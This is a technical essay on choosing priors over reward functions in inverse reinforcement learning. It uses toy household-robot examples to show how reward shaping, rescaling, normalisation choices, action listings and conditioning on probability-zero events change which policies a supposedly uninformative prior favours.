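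Redistribution changes how a reward depends on the outcome of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the robot leaves the crate on the kerb, and there is an even chance that the lorry comes. One reward function gives 10 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't, while another gives 4 if it comes and 6 if it doesn't. Both give the action an expected reward of 5, so they rank policies the same way. Redistribution can also give any reward to a step that never happens.

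These two reward functions are equivalent only while the odds stay even. If the lorry becomes 90% reliable, leaving the crate out is worth 9 under the first and 4.2 under the second. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when a learner's data can't reveal redistribution, every reward function has an indistinguishable partner that can mislead the learner badly after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. They also consider a stricter standard, which requires two reward functions to agree about all probability distributions over paths from the same starting state. Only shaping and positive scaling meet it. So before asking for a prior that ignores rewriting, the designer has to decide whether the robot will always work in the same environment.

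### Rewriting one preference and swapping two

Reflecting the sitting room turned $R_L$ into $R_R$, which is a different view of what the owner wants, so this symmetry can be a reason to give the two preferences equal weight. We can also call shaping a symmetry, but it turns $R_L$ into another reward function that favours the same chair. Shaping and rescaling give us more ways to write the same preference, which is no evidence of how probable that preference is compared with another.

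All the rewritten versions of $R_1$ lie in one orbit, and all those of $R_2$ lie in another. Invariance under rewriting would constrain the weights within each orbit but not how weight is divided between the two. A designer could still give a weight of 0.7 to the owner who wants the papers gone and 0.3 to the one who is saving them.

Treating rewritten versions of the same preferences as separate candidates can change what the robot does. Suppose a designer lists $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_1+3$, and gives each a weight of one third. The average scores are about 7.7 for recycling, 4.3 for the second crate and 7 for the cellar, so the robot recycles the papers. With only $R_1$ and $R_2$ on the list, it chose the cellar. The same problem arose with the red ball and its shades, but here the extra entry isn't even a finer description of $R_1$.

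### Why the fully invariant prior doesn't exist

If we keep all the reward functions, no probability distribution over them can be invariant under every rewriting that preserves the preferences. Shaping and redistribution both add something to a reward function, so we can treat them as shifts. We have already seen that no probability distribution over a single quantity on a line is invariant under every shift. The same argument works for reward functions, even if we consider only shaping.

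No probability distribution over reward functions is unchanged by all potential shaping. To see why, choose a step $x$ from one state $s$ to a different state, and let $\Phi$ be $-1$ at $s$ and 0 everywhere else. Shaping with $k\Phi$ raises $R(x)$ by $k$, so if the distribution were unchanged, the events $k\le R(x)<k+1$, one for each integer $k$, would all have the same probability. As on the line, infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

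Rescaling leaves exactly one possibility. Let $\|R\|$ be the largest reward in absolute value, and suppose that multiplying every reward function by any positive number $c$ leaves the distribution unchanged. Then for every $t>0$,

$$P(\|R\|\le t)=P(\|cR\|\le t)=P(\|R\|\le t/c)$$

Since $c$ can be any positive number, this probability is the same for every $t$. It must approach 1 as $t$ grows, because every reward function on a finite set of steps has some largest reward. So it equals 1 for every $t$, no matter how small, and therefore $P(R=0)=1$. The only prior invariant under rescaling thus puts all its probability on the owner not caring about anything. Requiring invariance under shaping as well rules out this prior too, because shaping turns the zero reward function into others.

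Evidence can't turn an improper prior over reward functions into a proper posterior, though Jaynes would probably have accepted such a prior here and relied on evidence to do so. In the choice model of Ramachandran and Amir, shaping changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior has infinite total weight along the directions of shaping, the posterior will too, however long the robot watches.

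When we know $\alpha$, the same choice model contains information about scale, since a person with larger rewards makes fewer mistakes. But if the prior for the scale $c$ is proportional to $1/c$, no finite record of choices can make the posterior proper. As $c$ approaches 0, the person's choices become uniformly random, and the likelihood of $n$ choices among $m$ actions approaches $m^{-n}$, which is positive. The prior has infinite weight near $c=0$, so its product with the likelihood does too.

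### One representative for each preference

The usual fix is to assign probabilities to preferences instead of to reward functions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard construction for shaping. It groups all the reward functions that differ from $r$ by shaping into one equivalence class and works with the space of these classes. In practice, we choose one member to represent each class. Any prior over classes, with equal weights or not, then does not depend on how the preferences are written.

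Ignoring the redundancy can also make learning harder. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, searched for reward functions that explain a set of demonstrations. A standard search method assumes that reward functions with similar parameters fit the data about equally well, and that the fit of one is little evidence about the fit of another with very different parameters. Their first attempt gave poor results because equivalent reward functions can have very different parameters. Mapping equivalent reward functions to the same point improved the search.

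Researchers who compare reward functions have developed several ways of choosing representatives. EPIC, a measure of distance introduced by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, replaces each reward function with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from one distribution and $A$ is an action drawn from another. Adding a potential to $R$ changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so every shaped version of $R$ has the same $C(R)$. EPIC then compares two representatives by their correlation, which positive scaling doesn't affect. The designer chooses the distributions of states and actions. Gleave and colleagues prove that the shaping is more sensitive to the rewards of steps that are probable under those distributions, so a different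 choice gives a different representative.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a whole family of distances, which also remove redistribution. To build one, we choose a linear rule that picks one member of each class, divide the result by some measure of its size, and then measure the distance between the results. One valid rule uses any policy $\pi$ we like. If $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$, the representative is

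$$c(R)(s,a,s')=E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a similar rule to recover a reward function from behaviour. It requires the average reward in each state, under a reference distribution $\mu$ over actions, to equal a known number $g(s)$. The paper proves that, for a softmax model of choice, exactly one reward function then fits the behaviour. Setting $g=0$ gives the same representative as the rule above with $\pi=\mu$. Doing nothing then always has a reward of 0 if $\mu$ puts all its weight on doing nothing, and the rewards in each state add up to 0 if $\mu$ is uniform. The paper also shows that the normalisation doesn't affect how any two policies compare, as long as the transition probabilities and discount rate stay fixed.

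This freedom causes no trouble when we compare policies under one reward function, but it does when we define a uniform prior. The robot has three options: recycling, the second crate and the cellar. For a single decision, rewriting their scores means adding the same number to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number. If we require the scores to add up to 0 and their squares to add up to 1, the representatives form a circle. If we then spread the prior uniformly around the circle, each option has a 1/3 chance of being the owner's favourite, because exchanging options only rotates or reflects the circle.

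Now suppose we set the cellar's score to 0 instead and require the squares of the other two scores to add up to 1. The representatives again form a circle, and we can again spread the weight uniformly. The cellar is the favourite only if both other scores are negative, which happens on a quarter of the circle, so it gets 1/4 of the weight. The other options get 3/8 each. If we had set recycling's score to 0 instead, the cellar would have got 3/8.

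| Normalisation | Recycling is best | Second crate is best | Cellar is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cellar scores 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Recycling scores 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The first row treats the options as interchangeable, but they aren't, because nobody can get the papers back from the lorry. The first row also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the designer lists a blue second crate and a green second crate separately, each of the four entries has a 1/4 chance of being the favourite, and the cellar's chance falls.

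Even if all three options were interchangeable, we would still have to choose a measure of size and a distance. Suppose the scores add up to 0, and we scale them so that the best exceeds the worst by 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the gap between the best and worst policies is a legitimate measure of size. The representatives now form a hexagon instead of a circle. The probability that the middle option is more than three quarters of the way up from the worst to the best is 0.25 if equal lengths along the hexagon get equal weight, but about 0.23 if equal angles at its centre do. STARC distances may use either straight lines or angles.

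Skalse and colleagues present their distances as essentially unique. They prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret, the loss from optimising one reward function when the other is correct. Any two distances with this property agree up to constant factors, meaning that there are positive numbers $\ell$ and $u$ such that one distance always lies between $\ell$ and $u$ times the other. Two such distances therefore treat the same reward functions as equivalent, but they can differ on which regions have equal size, and a uniform prior depends on those sizes.

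Their experiments show how much the details of a distance measure can matter, even for predicting regret. They compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. With one STARC rule for choosing representatives, replacing the square root of the sum of squares with the sum of absolute values raised the correlation with regret from 0.856 to 0.873. With EPIC's rule, switching to measures based on the largest absolute value reduced the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. These results could help someone choose a distance, but they aren't evidence about which preferences people are likely to have.

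### An exchange rate between two goods

The same difficulty arises with a single unknown number. Suppose a person's reward function is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are amounts of two goods and both weights are positive. Scaling both weights by the same positive factor doesn't change the person's preferences, so only the ratio $\rho=w_1/w_2$ matters, which is the number of units of the second good the person would trade for one unit of the first. Suppose we know only that $\rho$ lies between 1/3 and 3. How likely is it to be at most 2?

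If we set $w_2=1$, the unknown weight is $\rho$, and a uniform prior on it gives a probability of $(2-\tfrac13)/(3-\tfrac13)=0.625$. If we set $w_1=1$, the unknown weight is $1/\rho$, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. It must be at least 1/2, which has a probability of about 0.938 under a uniform prior. If we make the weights add up to 1, the unknown is the first good's share of the total, $\rho/(1+\rho)$. A uniform prior on this share, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4, gives a probability of 0.833 that it is at most 2/3, as required. We could also treat equal ratios as equal steps, as in Jaynes's prior for a scale, and make $\log\rho$ uniform.

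| Quantity assumed uniform | Implied density of $\rho$ | Chance that $\rho\le1$ | Chance that $\rho\le2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | $3/8$ | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| $1/\rho$ | $3/(8\rho^2)$ | 0.750 | 0.938 |
| $\log\rho$ | $1/(2\rho\ln3)$ | 0.500 | 0.815 |
| Share of the first good | $2/(1+\rho)^2$ | 0.500 | 0.833 |

The priors in the first two rows would lead to different decisions. Offered one unit of either good, a robot that sets $w_2=1$ and makes $\rho$ uniform expects the first good to be worth 5/3 and the second to be worth 1, so it takes the first. A robot that sets $w_1=1$ and makes $1/\rho$ uniform expects the first to be worth 1 and the second to be worth 5/3, so it takes the second. Part of this difference comes from the units of the two reward functions, but the priors also disagree about which good the person probably prefers.

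For $\rho$ between 1/3 and 3, distances in $\rho$ and in $1/\rho$ also agree up to constant factors. Since $|1/\rho-1/\rho'|=|\rho-\rho'|/(\rho\rho')$, one distance is always between 1/9 and 9 times the other. But the chance that $\rho$ is at most 2 rises from 0.625 to 0.938 when the prior is uniform in $1/\rho$ instead of $\rho$.

If we have no information that distinguishes the goods, swapping them should leave the prior unchanged. The swap turns $\rho$ into $1/\rho$, which rules out the first two rows. The other two rows satisfy the symmetry but still disagree. Requiring $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$ and making the angle of the point $(w_1,w_2)$ uniform also satisfies it, and gives a third answer, 0.847. As with wine and water, the swap fixes only the chance that $\rho$ is at most 1, which is one half. We can put any share of the other half between 1 and 2, so the chance that $\rho$ is at most 2 can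 be anything from 0.5 to 1.

Not knowing whether the first good comes singly or in packs of six could be a reason to use $\log\rho$. Changing the pack size multiplies $\rho$ by a constant, which shifts $\log\rho$ by a constant and preserves the shape of the prior. But it would also move the limits of 1/3 and 3. Anyone who can state those limits already knows the pack sizes, so I see no reason for the prior to respect a change in them.

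### Priors built from a model of the data

Statisticians have standard answers to the problem of reparameterisation. The best known is the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys. It measures the distance between nearby hypotheses by how easily the data could tell them apart. For an unknown number $\theta$ and data $x$, the Fisher information is

$$I(\theta)=E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x\mid\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

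where the average is over the data that $\theta$ would produce. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. If we describe the same hypotheses by a new variable $\phi$, the chain rule gives

$$\sqrt{I(\phi)}=\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|$$

This is the change-of-variables formula for a density. So two statisticians, one starting from $\rho$ and the other from $1/\rho$, will reach the same prior if they use the same model of the data.

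Reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, maximise the information that we expect the data to add to the prior, in the limit of many repetitions of the experiment. With one unknown number and a well-behaved model, the result is usually the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, it can depend on which ones the statistician considers most important.

In value learning, a model of the data has to include a model of how the person chooses and a list of the choices they will face. Suppose we plan to offer the person one unit of the first good or $k$ units of the second. Set $w_2=1$, and use the choice model of Ramachandran and Amir with $\alpha=2$. The probability that the person takes the first good is

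$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\rho-k)}}$$

The Fisher information is $4q(1-q)$, so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. It is highest at $\rho=k$, where the person's choice is hardest to predict. The prior probability that $\rho$ is at most 2 is about 0.77 if we plan to offer one unit of the second good, and about 0.40 if we plan to offer three. The prior changes with the offer we plan to make, even though the person's values stay the same.

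The prior also depends on what $\alpha$ means. If we set $w_1=1$ and keep $\alpha=2$, we assume the person is as reliable per unit of the first good's value as we previously assumed they were per unit of the second's. This is a different model of choice, and with $k=1$ it raises the chance from 0.77 to about 0.93. So the Jeffreys prior removes the effect of renaming the unknown, but not that of a normalisation that changes the predictions.

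The Jeffreys prior handles shaping better. On the space of all reward functions, the Fisher information is zero in the directions of shaping, because moving in those directions doesn't change the predictions. The Jeffreys prior therefore doesn't exist there until we group equivalent reward functions into classes. Different linear rules for choosing a representative of each class are then different coordinates for the same classes, and the prior stays the same if the model's predictions do.

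A designer who takes this route has to be confident in the choice model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. With a Jeffreys prior, a mistaken model affects both the robot's initial weights and how it learns from behaviour.

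Many statisticians defend these priors as conventions for letting the data dominate, without claiming that they describe anyone's beliefs. That defence is reasonable when more data will eventually outweigh the prior. It doesn't help with the newspapers, because the robot's observations can't separate $R_1$ from $R_2$, so a prior based on how well the data separate hypotheses can't determine how to divide the weight between them.

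## Does a uniform prior over rewards treat behaviours equally?

The simplest prior for a designer with no opinion about the owner makes all values of a reward between two limits equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this prior for Bayesian IRL. They give each state its own reward, cite the principle of maximum entropy to treat the rewards as independent, and suggest a uniform distribution from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$ for anyone who is "completely agnostic". The possible reward functions then fill a square when there are two states, and a box with one dimension per state when there are more.

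Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior over a box for only some tasks. Where most states have negligible rewards, they prefer a distribution that peaks at zero. Where a few goal states are worth far more than the rest, they prefer one that peaks at both the lowest and highest allowed rewards. For an adventure game, they use a prior in which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, because whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

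Without the limits, a prior that gives equal weight to all reward functions is improper. Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying it anyway if we don't want to choose $R_{\max}$. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, explain why it fails for a learner that averages over the feasible set. The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under an assumed model of how the person chooses. Rescaling a reward function preserves optimal behaviour, so the set is unbounded, and the average over it diverges unless we restrict the set, for example to a box.

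The box also makes computation easier. Ramachandran and Amir prove that sampling from the posterior is fast if $R_{\max}$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. They say that this does no harm, since we can scale the rewards up again afterwards. But the size of the box is also an assumption about behaviour. Suppose the person makes a single choice between two options, and $\alpha=1$ in their choice model. If $R_{\max}=1$, the two rewards differ by at most 2, so the person picks the better option at most 88% of the time. If $R_{\max}=10$, the prior gives a 79% chance that they pick it at least 90% of the time. Scaling up the rewards afterwards doesn't help a learner that has already interpreted the behaviour as nearly random. Raising $\alpha$ to compensate would remove the guarantee of fast sampling.

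If the person always chooses optimally, the size of the box doesn't affect which policy is best, but its shape still does.

### Two rooms and four policies

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over the box can make some policies more probable than others. Their example has two states, which we can picture as a hall and a study. In the hall, the owner can stay or go into the study. In the study, the owner can read or type, and remains there either way. Each of the four actions has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between $-1$ and 1. The discount rate is close to 1, so the one-time reward for entering the study is negligible compared with rewards that repeat forever.

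A policy covers even the states that the person never reaches, so there are four deterministic policies. Staying in the hall, with a readiness to read if ever in the study, is optimal when $r_{\text{stay}}\ge r_{\text{read}}\ge r_{\text{type}}$. The volume of the box in which this holds is

$$2\int_{-1}^{1}\int_{r_{\text{type}}}^{1}\int_{r_{\text{read}}}^{1}dr_{\text{stay}}\,dr_{\text{read}}\,dr_{\text{type}}=\frac83$$

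where the 2 in front comes from the reward for walking to the study, which can take any value. The whole box has volume $2^4=16$, so this policy has a probability of 1/6. We can get the same answer without the integral, because three independent rewards have six equally probable orderings.

| Policy | When it is optimal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall, and read if ever in the study | stay > read > type | 1/6 |
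| Stay in the hall, and type if ever in the study | stay > type > read | 1/6 |
| Go to the study and read | read is highest | 1/3 |
| Go to the study and type | type is highest | 1/3 |

Lazzati and Metelli hold that a truly uninformative prior would give each policy a probability of 1/4. They call the box biased because it gives the policies unequal probabilities, which amounts to assuming prior knowledge that we don't have.

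But the box does give staying, reading and typing the same 1/3 chance of being the owner's favourite way to spend the time. The policies have different probabilities because the list of policies splits the owners who like the hall best into two groups, according to what they would do in a room they never enter. If all four policies had equal weight, the chance that the owner stays in the hall would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. This is the same problem as with the red ball, and it isn't obvious that the list of policies is the neutral one.

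In the setting that Ramachandran and Amir used, where rewards depend only on the state, it can be impossible to give policies equal weight. Suppose that in each room the owner can either stay or switch to the other room, and cares only about which room they are in. Lazzati and Metelli show that switching at every step is then optimal only if both rooms have exactly the same reward. This has probability zero in the box and under any other prior with a density, so no such prior can give that policy a weight of 1/4. It is also hard to see why a prior should, since someone who prefers one of the rooms has no reason to walk back and forth forever.

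### Making every policy equally probable

To equalise the policies, Lazzati and Metelli put limits on the consequences of the rewards instead of on the rewards themselves. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from starting there and acting optimally. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, minus $V(s)$. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for a worse one. We can write any reward function in terms of its values and advantages:

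$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+A(s,a)$$

A deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when the advantage $A$ is zero for the actions $\pi$ takes and zero or negative for the others. With $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, that leaves $n$ values and $n(m-1)$ advantages to choose. Lazzati and Metelli let each value range from $-C_1k_\pi$ to $C_1k_\pi$ and each advantage from $-C_2$ to 0, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $k_\pi$ is a correction that depends on the policy.

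The correction is needed because converting values and advantages into rewards changes volumes. The conversion multiplies them by $D_\pi=|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under $\pi$. This number does the same job as the correcting factor in the change-of-variables formula. Setting $k_\pi=D_\pi^{-1/n}$ makes it cancel:

$$D_\pi\,(2C_1k_\pi)^n\,C_2^{\,n(m-1)}=(2C_1)^n\,C_2^{\,n(m-1)}$$

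The right side doesn't depend on $\pi$, so a uniform prior over this new region makes all deterministic policies equally probable.

In the two rooms with $\gamma=0.9$, $D_\pi$ is 0.01 if the owner stays in the hall and 0.1 if the owner goes to the study. The corrections are therefore 10 and about 3.16, so the new prior allows an owner who stays in the hall to have values about three times as large as those of an owner who goes to the study. These numbers depend on the layout of the house, so if we moved a door, we would have to change our prior about what the owner wants, just as the Jeffreys prior changed with the offer we planned to make.

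A learner that gets no further evidence needs only the average reward function in the feasible set. Under the new prior, we can work it out by hand. The values average zero, because their limits are symmetric. An action that the demonstrator took has an advantage of zero, and one that the demonstrator rejected has an average advantage of $-C_2/2$. In a state that the demonstrator never visited, each action is the best one in $1/m$ of the policies, so its average advantage is $-\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{C_2}{2}$. Adding $C_2/2$ to everything and dividing by $C_2/2$ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives

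$$\bar r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the demonstrator took } a \text{ in } s\\0&\text{if the demonstrator visited } s \text{ and took another action}\\1/m&\text{if the demonstrator never visited } s\end{cases}$$

A robot can compute this from just a list of the states the person visited and the actions they took there. Planning with $\bar r$ in the original environment reproduces the demonstrated behaviour.

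Lazzati and Metelli also calculate the average reward for unequal weights over policies. The 1s and 0s stay the same, and only the rewards in unvisited states change, because all the policies consistent with the demonstration agree in the states that the person visited. Their prior therefore affects the learner's average reward mainly in the unvisited states.

### Replaying actions in a new environment

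The average reward is meant to carry behaviour over to new environments. Lazzati and Metelli tried it on 10-by-10 grids with five actions: a step in each of four directions, and staying put. In the new environment they reversed the directions, so that "left" moved the robot right. A demonstrator who took a few steps to the right in the old grid might have wanted to reach a particular square, or might have liked choosing the action "right".

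In these simulations, the learner tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the squares where the demonstrator had taken them. Its behaviour closely resembled that of a policy designed to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each square. They differed mainly in that the learner treated all visited squares alike, while the matching policy gave more weight to the squares the demonstrator had visited most. Planning with an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set produced behaviour that bore little relation to the demonstrator's. The simulations didn't score any of these policies against a true reward function, so they don't show whether the demonstrator would have wanted the learner's behaviour.

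As an example of replaying, suppose the demonstrator takes three steps right and then stops, and the robot starts from the same square with reversed arrows. If the robot's discount rate is 0.95, its best plan is to press "left" three times for no reward, which takes it to the demonstrator's final square, and then stay there earning 1 at every step, for a return of about 17.1. If its discount rate is 0.7, the same plan has a return of only 1.1. The robot then does better by pressing "right" in its starting square, which moves it left into an unvisited square, and coming back to press "right" again, for a return of about 2.2. The average reward function is the same in both cases, so the discount rate alone determines whether the robot goes to the demonstrator's final square or keeps repeating the demonstrator's first keystroke.

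Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the demonstrator visited every state, the demonstrated policy is optimal under $\bar r$ in every new environment, regardless of patience. Taking the demonstrated action always earns 1, and nothing earns more, so the robot repeats the action even if its effects have reversed. This is sensible if the demonstrator valued the actions themselves, but bad if they were trying to reach a particular outcome.

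### Equal in one house, unequal in another

The new prior gives policies equal chances of being optimal only in the environment we built it for. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with another pair of two-state environments. Suppose the owner in the hall can sit or push at the study door, and can only read once in the study. While the door is locked, both actions leave the owner in the hall, and the prior gives each a 1/2 chance of being optimal. If the door is unlocked, pushing it moves the owner to the study permanently. With $C_1=1$, $C_2=2$ and a discount rate close to 1, the same prior then gives sitting a 1/3 chance of being optimal and pushing a 2/3 chance.

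In half of the prior, the owner prefers sitting to pushing. The rewards for sitting and reading have the same distribution there, so sitting beats reading half the time. In the other half, the reward for sitting is up to 2 points below the reward for pushing, and nothing lowers the reward for reading, so sitting beats reading only 1/6 of the time. The average of 1/2 and 1/6 is 1/3, which is how often sitting beats reading overall.

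The original box prior, however, is balanced if we average over environments. Lazzati and Metelli draw the transition probabilities uniformly at random from all the possibilities and show that every deterministic policy then has the same average probability of being optimal. The proof uses a symmetry between environments. For any two policies and any environment, there is an equally probable environment in which the actions those policies take have swapped effects, so any advantage one policy had in the first environment goes to the other in the second.

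This result explains the unequal probabilities in the two rooms. Before we know what the actions do, we can exchange their names without changing our information, so the policies are interchangeable. Learning that the study offers two activities and the hall only one breaks this symmetry. It gives us a reason to expect more owners to end up in the study, provided we still assume independent rewards for each activity. On this reading, the box's preference for the study follows from what we have learned about the house. The result doesn't extend to people who choose noisily, for whom policies can remain unequal even after averaging over environments.

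Lazzati and Metelli have a reply to the complaint that nobody's beliefs about an owner should depend on the floor plan. They don't assume that the demonstrator's reward function comes from their prior. They call the prior a "mathematical tool" for choosing a policy that is less optimistic than one based on an arbitrary feasible reward function and less conservative than one that guards against the worst case. This defence is fair, but it weakens their argument against the box. They objected that the box encodes knowledge we don't have, which is an objection to using the box as a belief. If neither prior expresses a belief, we have to compare how well the resulting policies serve the people who gave the demonstrations.

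### Listing an action twice

If equal weight for policies is supposed to be neutral, it shouldn't depend on how finely the designer describes the actions. We can test this in the two rooms by splitting one action into two, such as replacing "stay in the hall" with "sit in the hall" and "stand in the hall". Under the box prior, each new action gets its own independent reward. The discount rate is again close to 1.

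| Change to the list of actions | Chance of staying in the hall, box prior | Chance of staying in the hall, equal weight for policies |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| "Stay" becomes "sit" and "stand" | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| "Read" becomes "read silently" and "read aloud" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "Go to the study" becomes "walk there" and "run there" | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both priors fail the test, although they are sensitive to different changes. The box prior depends on how many activities can go on forever, so describing a single step in more detail doesn't affect it. Equal weight for policies depends on how many actions are available in the hall, so adding detail about the study doesn't change it.

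The extra entries can also change what a robot does. Suppose the owner has only ever stayed in the hall, and the hall is now closed for painting. The robot can go to the study, which has two possible actions, or to the kitchen, which has three. If we let the number of actions vary between rooms, the average reward of each action in an unvisited room is one divided by the number of actions there. That is 1/2 in the study and 1/3 in the kitchen, so the robot chooses the study. If the designer replaces "read" with "read a novel", "read a newspaper" and "read letters", the study has four actions with an average reward of 1/4 each, and the robot chooses the kitchen.

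If the designer tells the learner that certain entries must have the same reward, the box gives the original probabilities again. With policies, the designer would have to merge those entries before counting, because two policies that differ only in such an entry always tie. Either way, someone has to judge which differences the owner might care about. For example, the difference between sitting and standing may matter to an owner with a bad back but not to another owner.

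We can rely less on these judgements by collecting evidence that shrinks the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, someone states an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The feasible set contains the reward functions consistent with all the limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink it but never enlarge it. The paper reports that experiments in grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models agree with its theory.

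However, no demonstrator can rule out a reward function that gives every action the same reward, because it makes all policies optimal. To deal with the remaining ambiguity, Kim and colleagues adopt an idea related to Lazzati and Metelli's average. They also replace the box with a different normalisation, in which rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1. A uniform prior over those reward functions would give the four policies in the two rooms the same probabilities as a uniform prior over the box, because both make every ordering of the rewards equally probable.

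### When the behaviour is known exactly

So far, the demonstrator has always chosen optimally. The feasible set then has positive volume, so a uniform prior gives it a positive probability. If the demonstrator chooses noisily, we learn more about the reward from knowing the behaviour exactly. In Ramachandran and Amir's choice model, how often a person takes each action in a state determines the advantages of all the actions there, leaving only the state's value unknown.

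Take a single choice between two options with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $\alpha=1$. If we know that the person picks the first option with probability $q$, then

$$r_1-r_2=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The reward functions that satisfy this equation form a line across the square. A line has no area, so its prior probability is zero. Applying the usual rule for conditional probability would therefore require dividing zero by zero.

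When we condition on an event of probability zero, the result can depend on how we approximate the event. This is called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose a point is equally likely to be anywhere on a globe, and we learn that it lies on a certain circle around the globe's centre. If we treat the circle as the equator, we can approximate it by thin bands of latitude, and every part of the circle comes out equally probable. If we instead turn the globe and treat the same circle as a pair of meridians, we can approximate it by thin wedges, like slices of an orange. The wedges are widest halfway between the poles, so points there come out more probable than points near the poles.

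*A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) gives an example that carries over directly to rewards. Two independent quantities follow the same bell curve centred on zero, and we learn that they are equal. If we express this as a difference of 0, their common value is most likely to be near 0. If we express it as a ratio of 1, the density of that value is zero at 0.

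Whether we condition on the difference or the ratio of two rewards can affect a decision. Suppose $r_1$ and $r_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the person picks each option exactly half the time, so we conclude that $r_1=r_2$. If we condition on a difference of 0, we approximate the line $r_1=r_2$ by a strip of constant width, so every common value is equally probable and the average is 1/2. If we condition on a ratio of 1, we approximate the line by a wedge that widens as the rewards grow, so the common value $r$ has density $2r$ and the average is 2/3. A robot that also has a third option, known to be worth 0.6, should take it if we condition on the difference but not if we condition on the ratio.

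According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov answered the paradox by saying that we have to specify a partition, which here means the whole family of circles or lines from which we learned which one holds. Borel also asked for a realistic account of how we would make the measurement, in which the possible results have positive probability.

Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, argue that ordinary Bayesian inference avoids the paradox. A learner conditions on a random variable it observes, not on the bare fact that two rewards are equal, and this gives an essentially unique answer however we rescale the variable. In our example the learner observes $q$. Under the choice model above, $q$ depends only on the difference between the rewards, so their common value averages 1/2 and the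 robot takes the third option.

This answer seems right to me, but it depends on the choice model more than we might expect. A person might instead pick each option with probability proportional to its reward, so that $q=r_1/(r_1+r_2)$. If they pick each option half the time, $r_1=r_2$ as before. But $q$ now depends only on the ratio of the rewards, and their common value averages 2/3. Two learners could agree on the prior, the behaviour and the equality of the rewards, and still act differently because they assumed different choice models.

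The problem doesn't arise with a finite record of choices. Ten choices of each option have a positive probability under every reward function in the square, so Bayes' rule applies as usual. As the record grows, the posterior concentrates on the line in a way determined by the choice model, which provides the kind of measurement Borel asked for.

When no observed variable settles the matter, Trésor and Lukashchuk add a measure of distance to the model. They approximate the event with distributions concentrated ever closer to it, and prove that, for a given distance, the limit is unique if it exists. Their method makes the choice of distance explicit, but we still have to make that choice. In an experiment where they knew the geometry of the measurement, ignoring it could give badly calibrated probabilities. It is harder to see what experiment would reveal the correct distance for rewards,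 since moving along the line doesn't change the person's choices.

For noisy choosers, Lazzati and Metelli compare the sizes of the feasible sets in the dimensions that remain, such as the lengths of lines across the square. In the box from $-1$ to 1, $r_2$ spans a length of 2 along the line for a person with $q=1/2$, but about 1.31 for a person with $q=1/3$. They call the box biased here too, and again replace it with limits on values and advantages, which make the lengths equal.

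Equal lengths still don't make all frequencies equally probable, because we again have to decide which ranges of frequencies count as equal. For a single choice between two options, a uniform prior over the new region is uniform in the log odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Its density for $q$ is therefore proportional to $1/[q(1-q)]$, which is Jaynes's prior for an unknown probability of success, cut off at both ends. If the limits allow frequencies from 1% to 99%, this prior gives a 24% chance that $q$ lies between 25% and 75%, compared with 51% under a prior uniform in $q$.

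## What happens when the symmetry is slightly broken?

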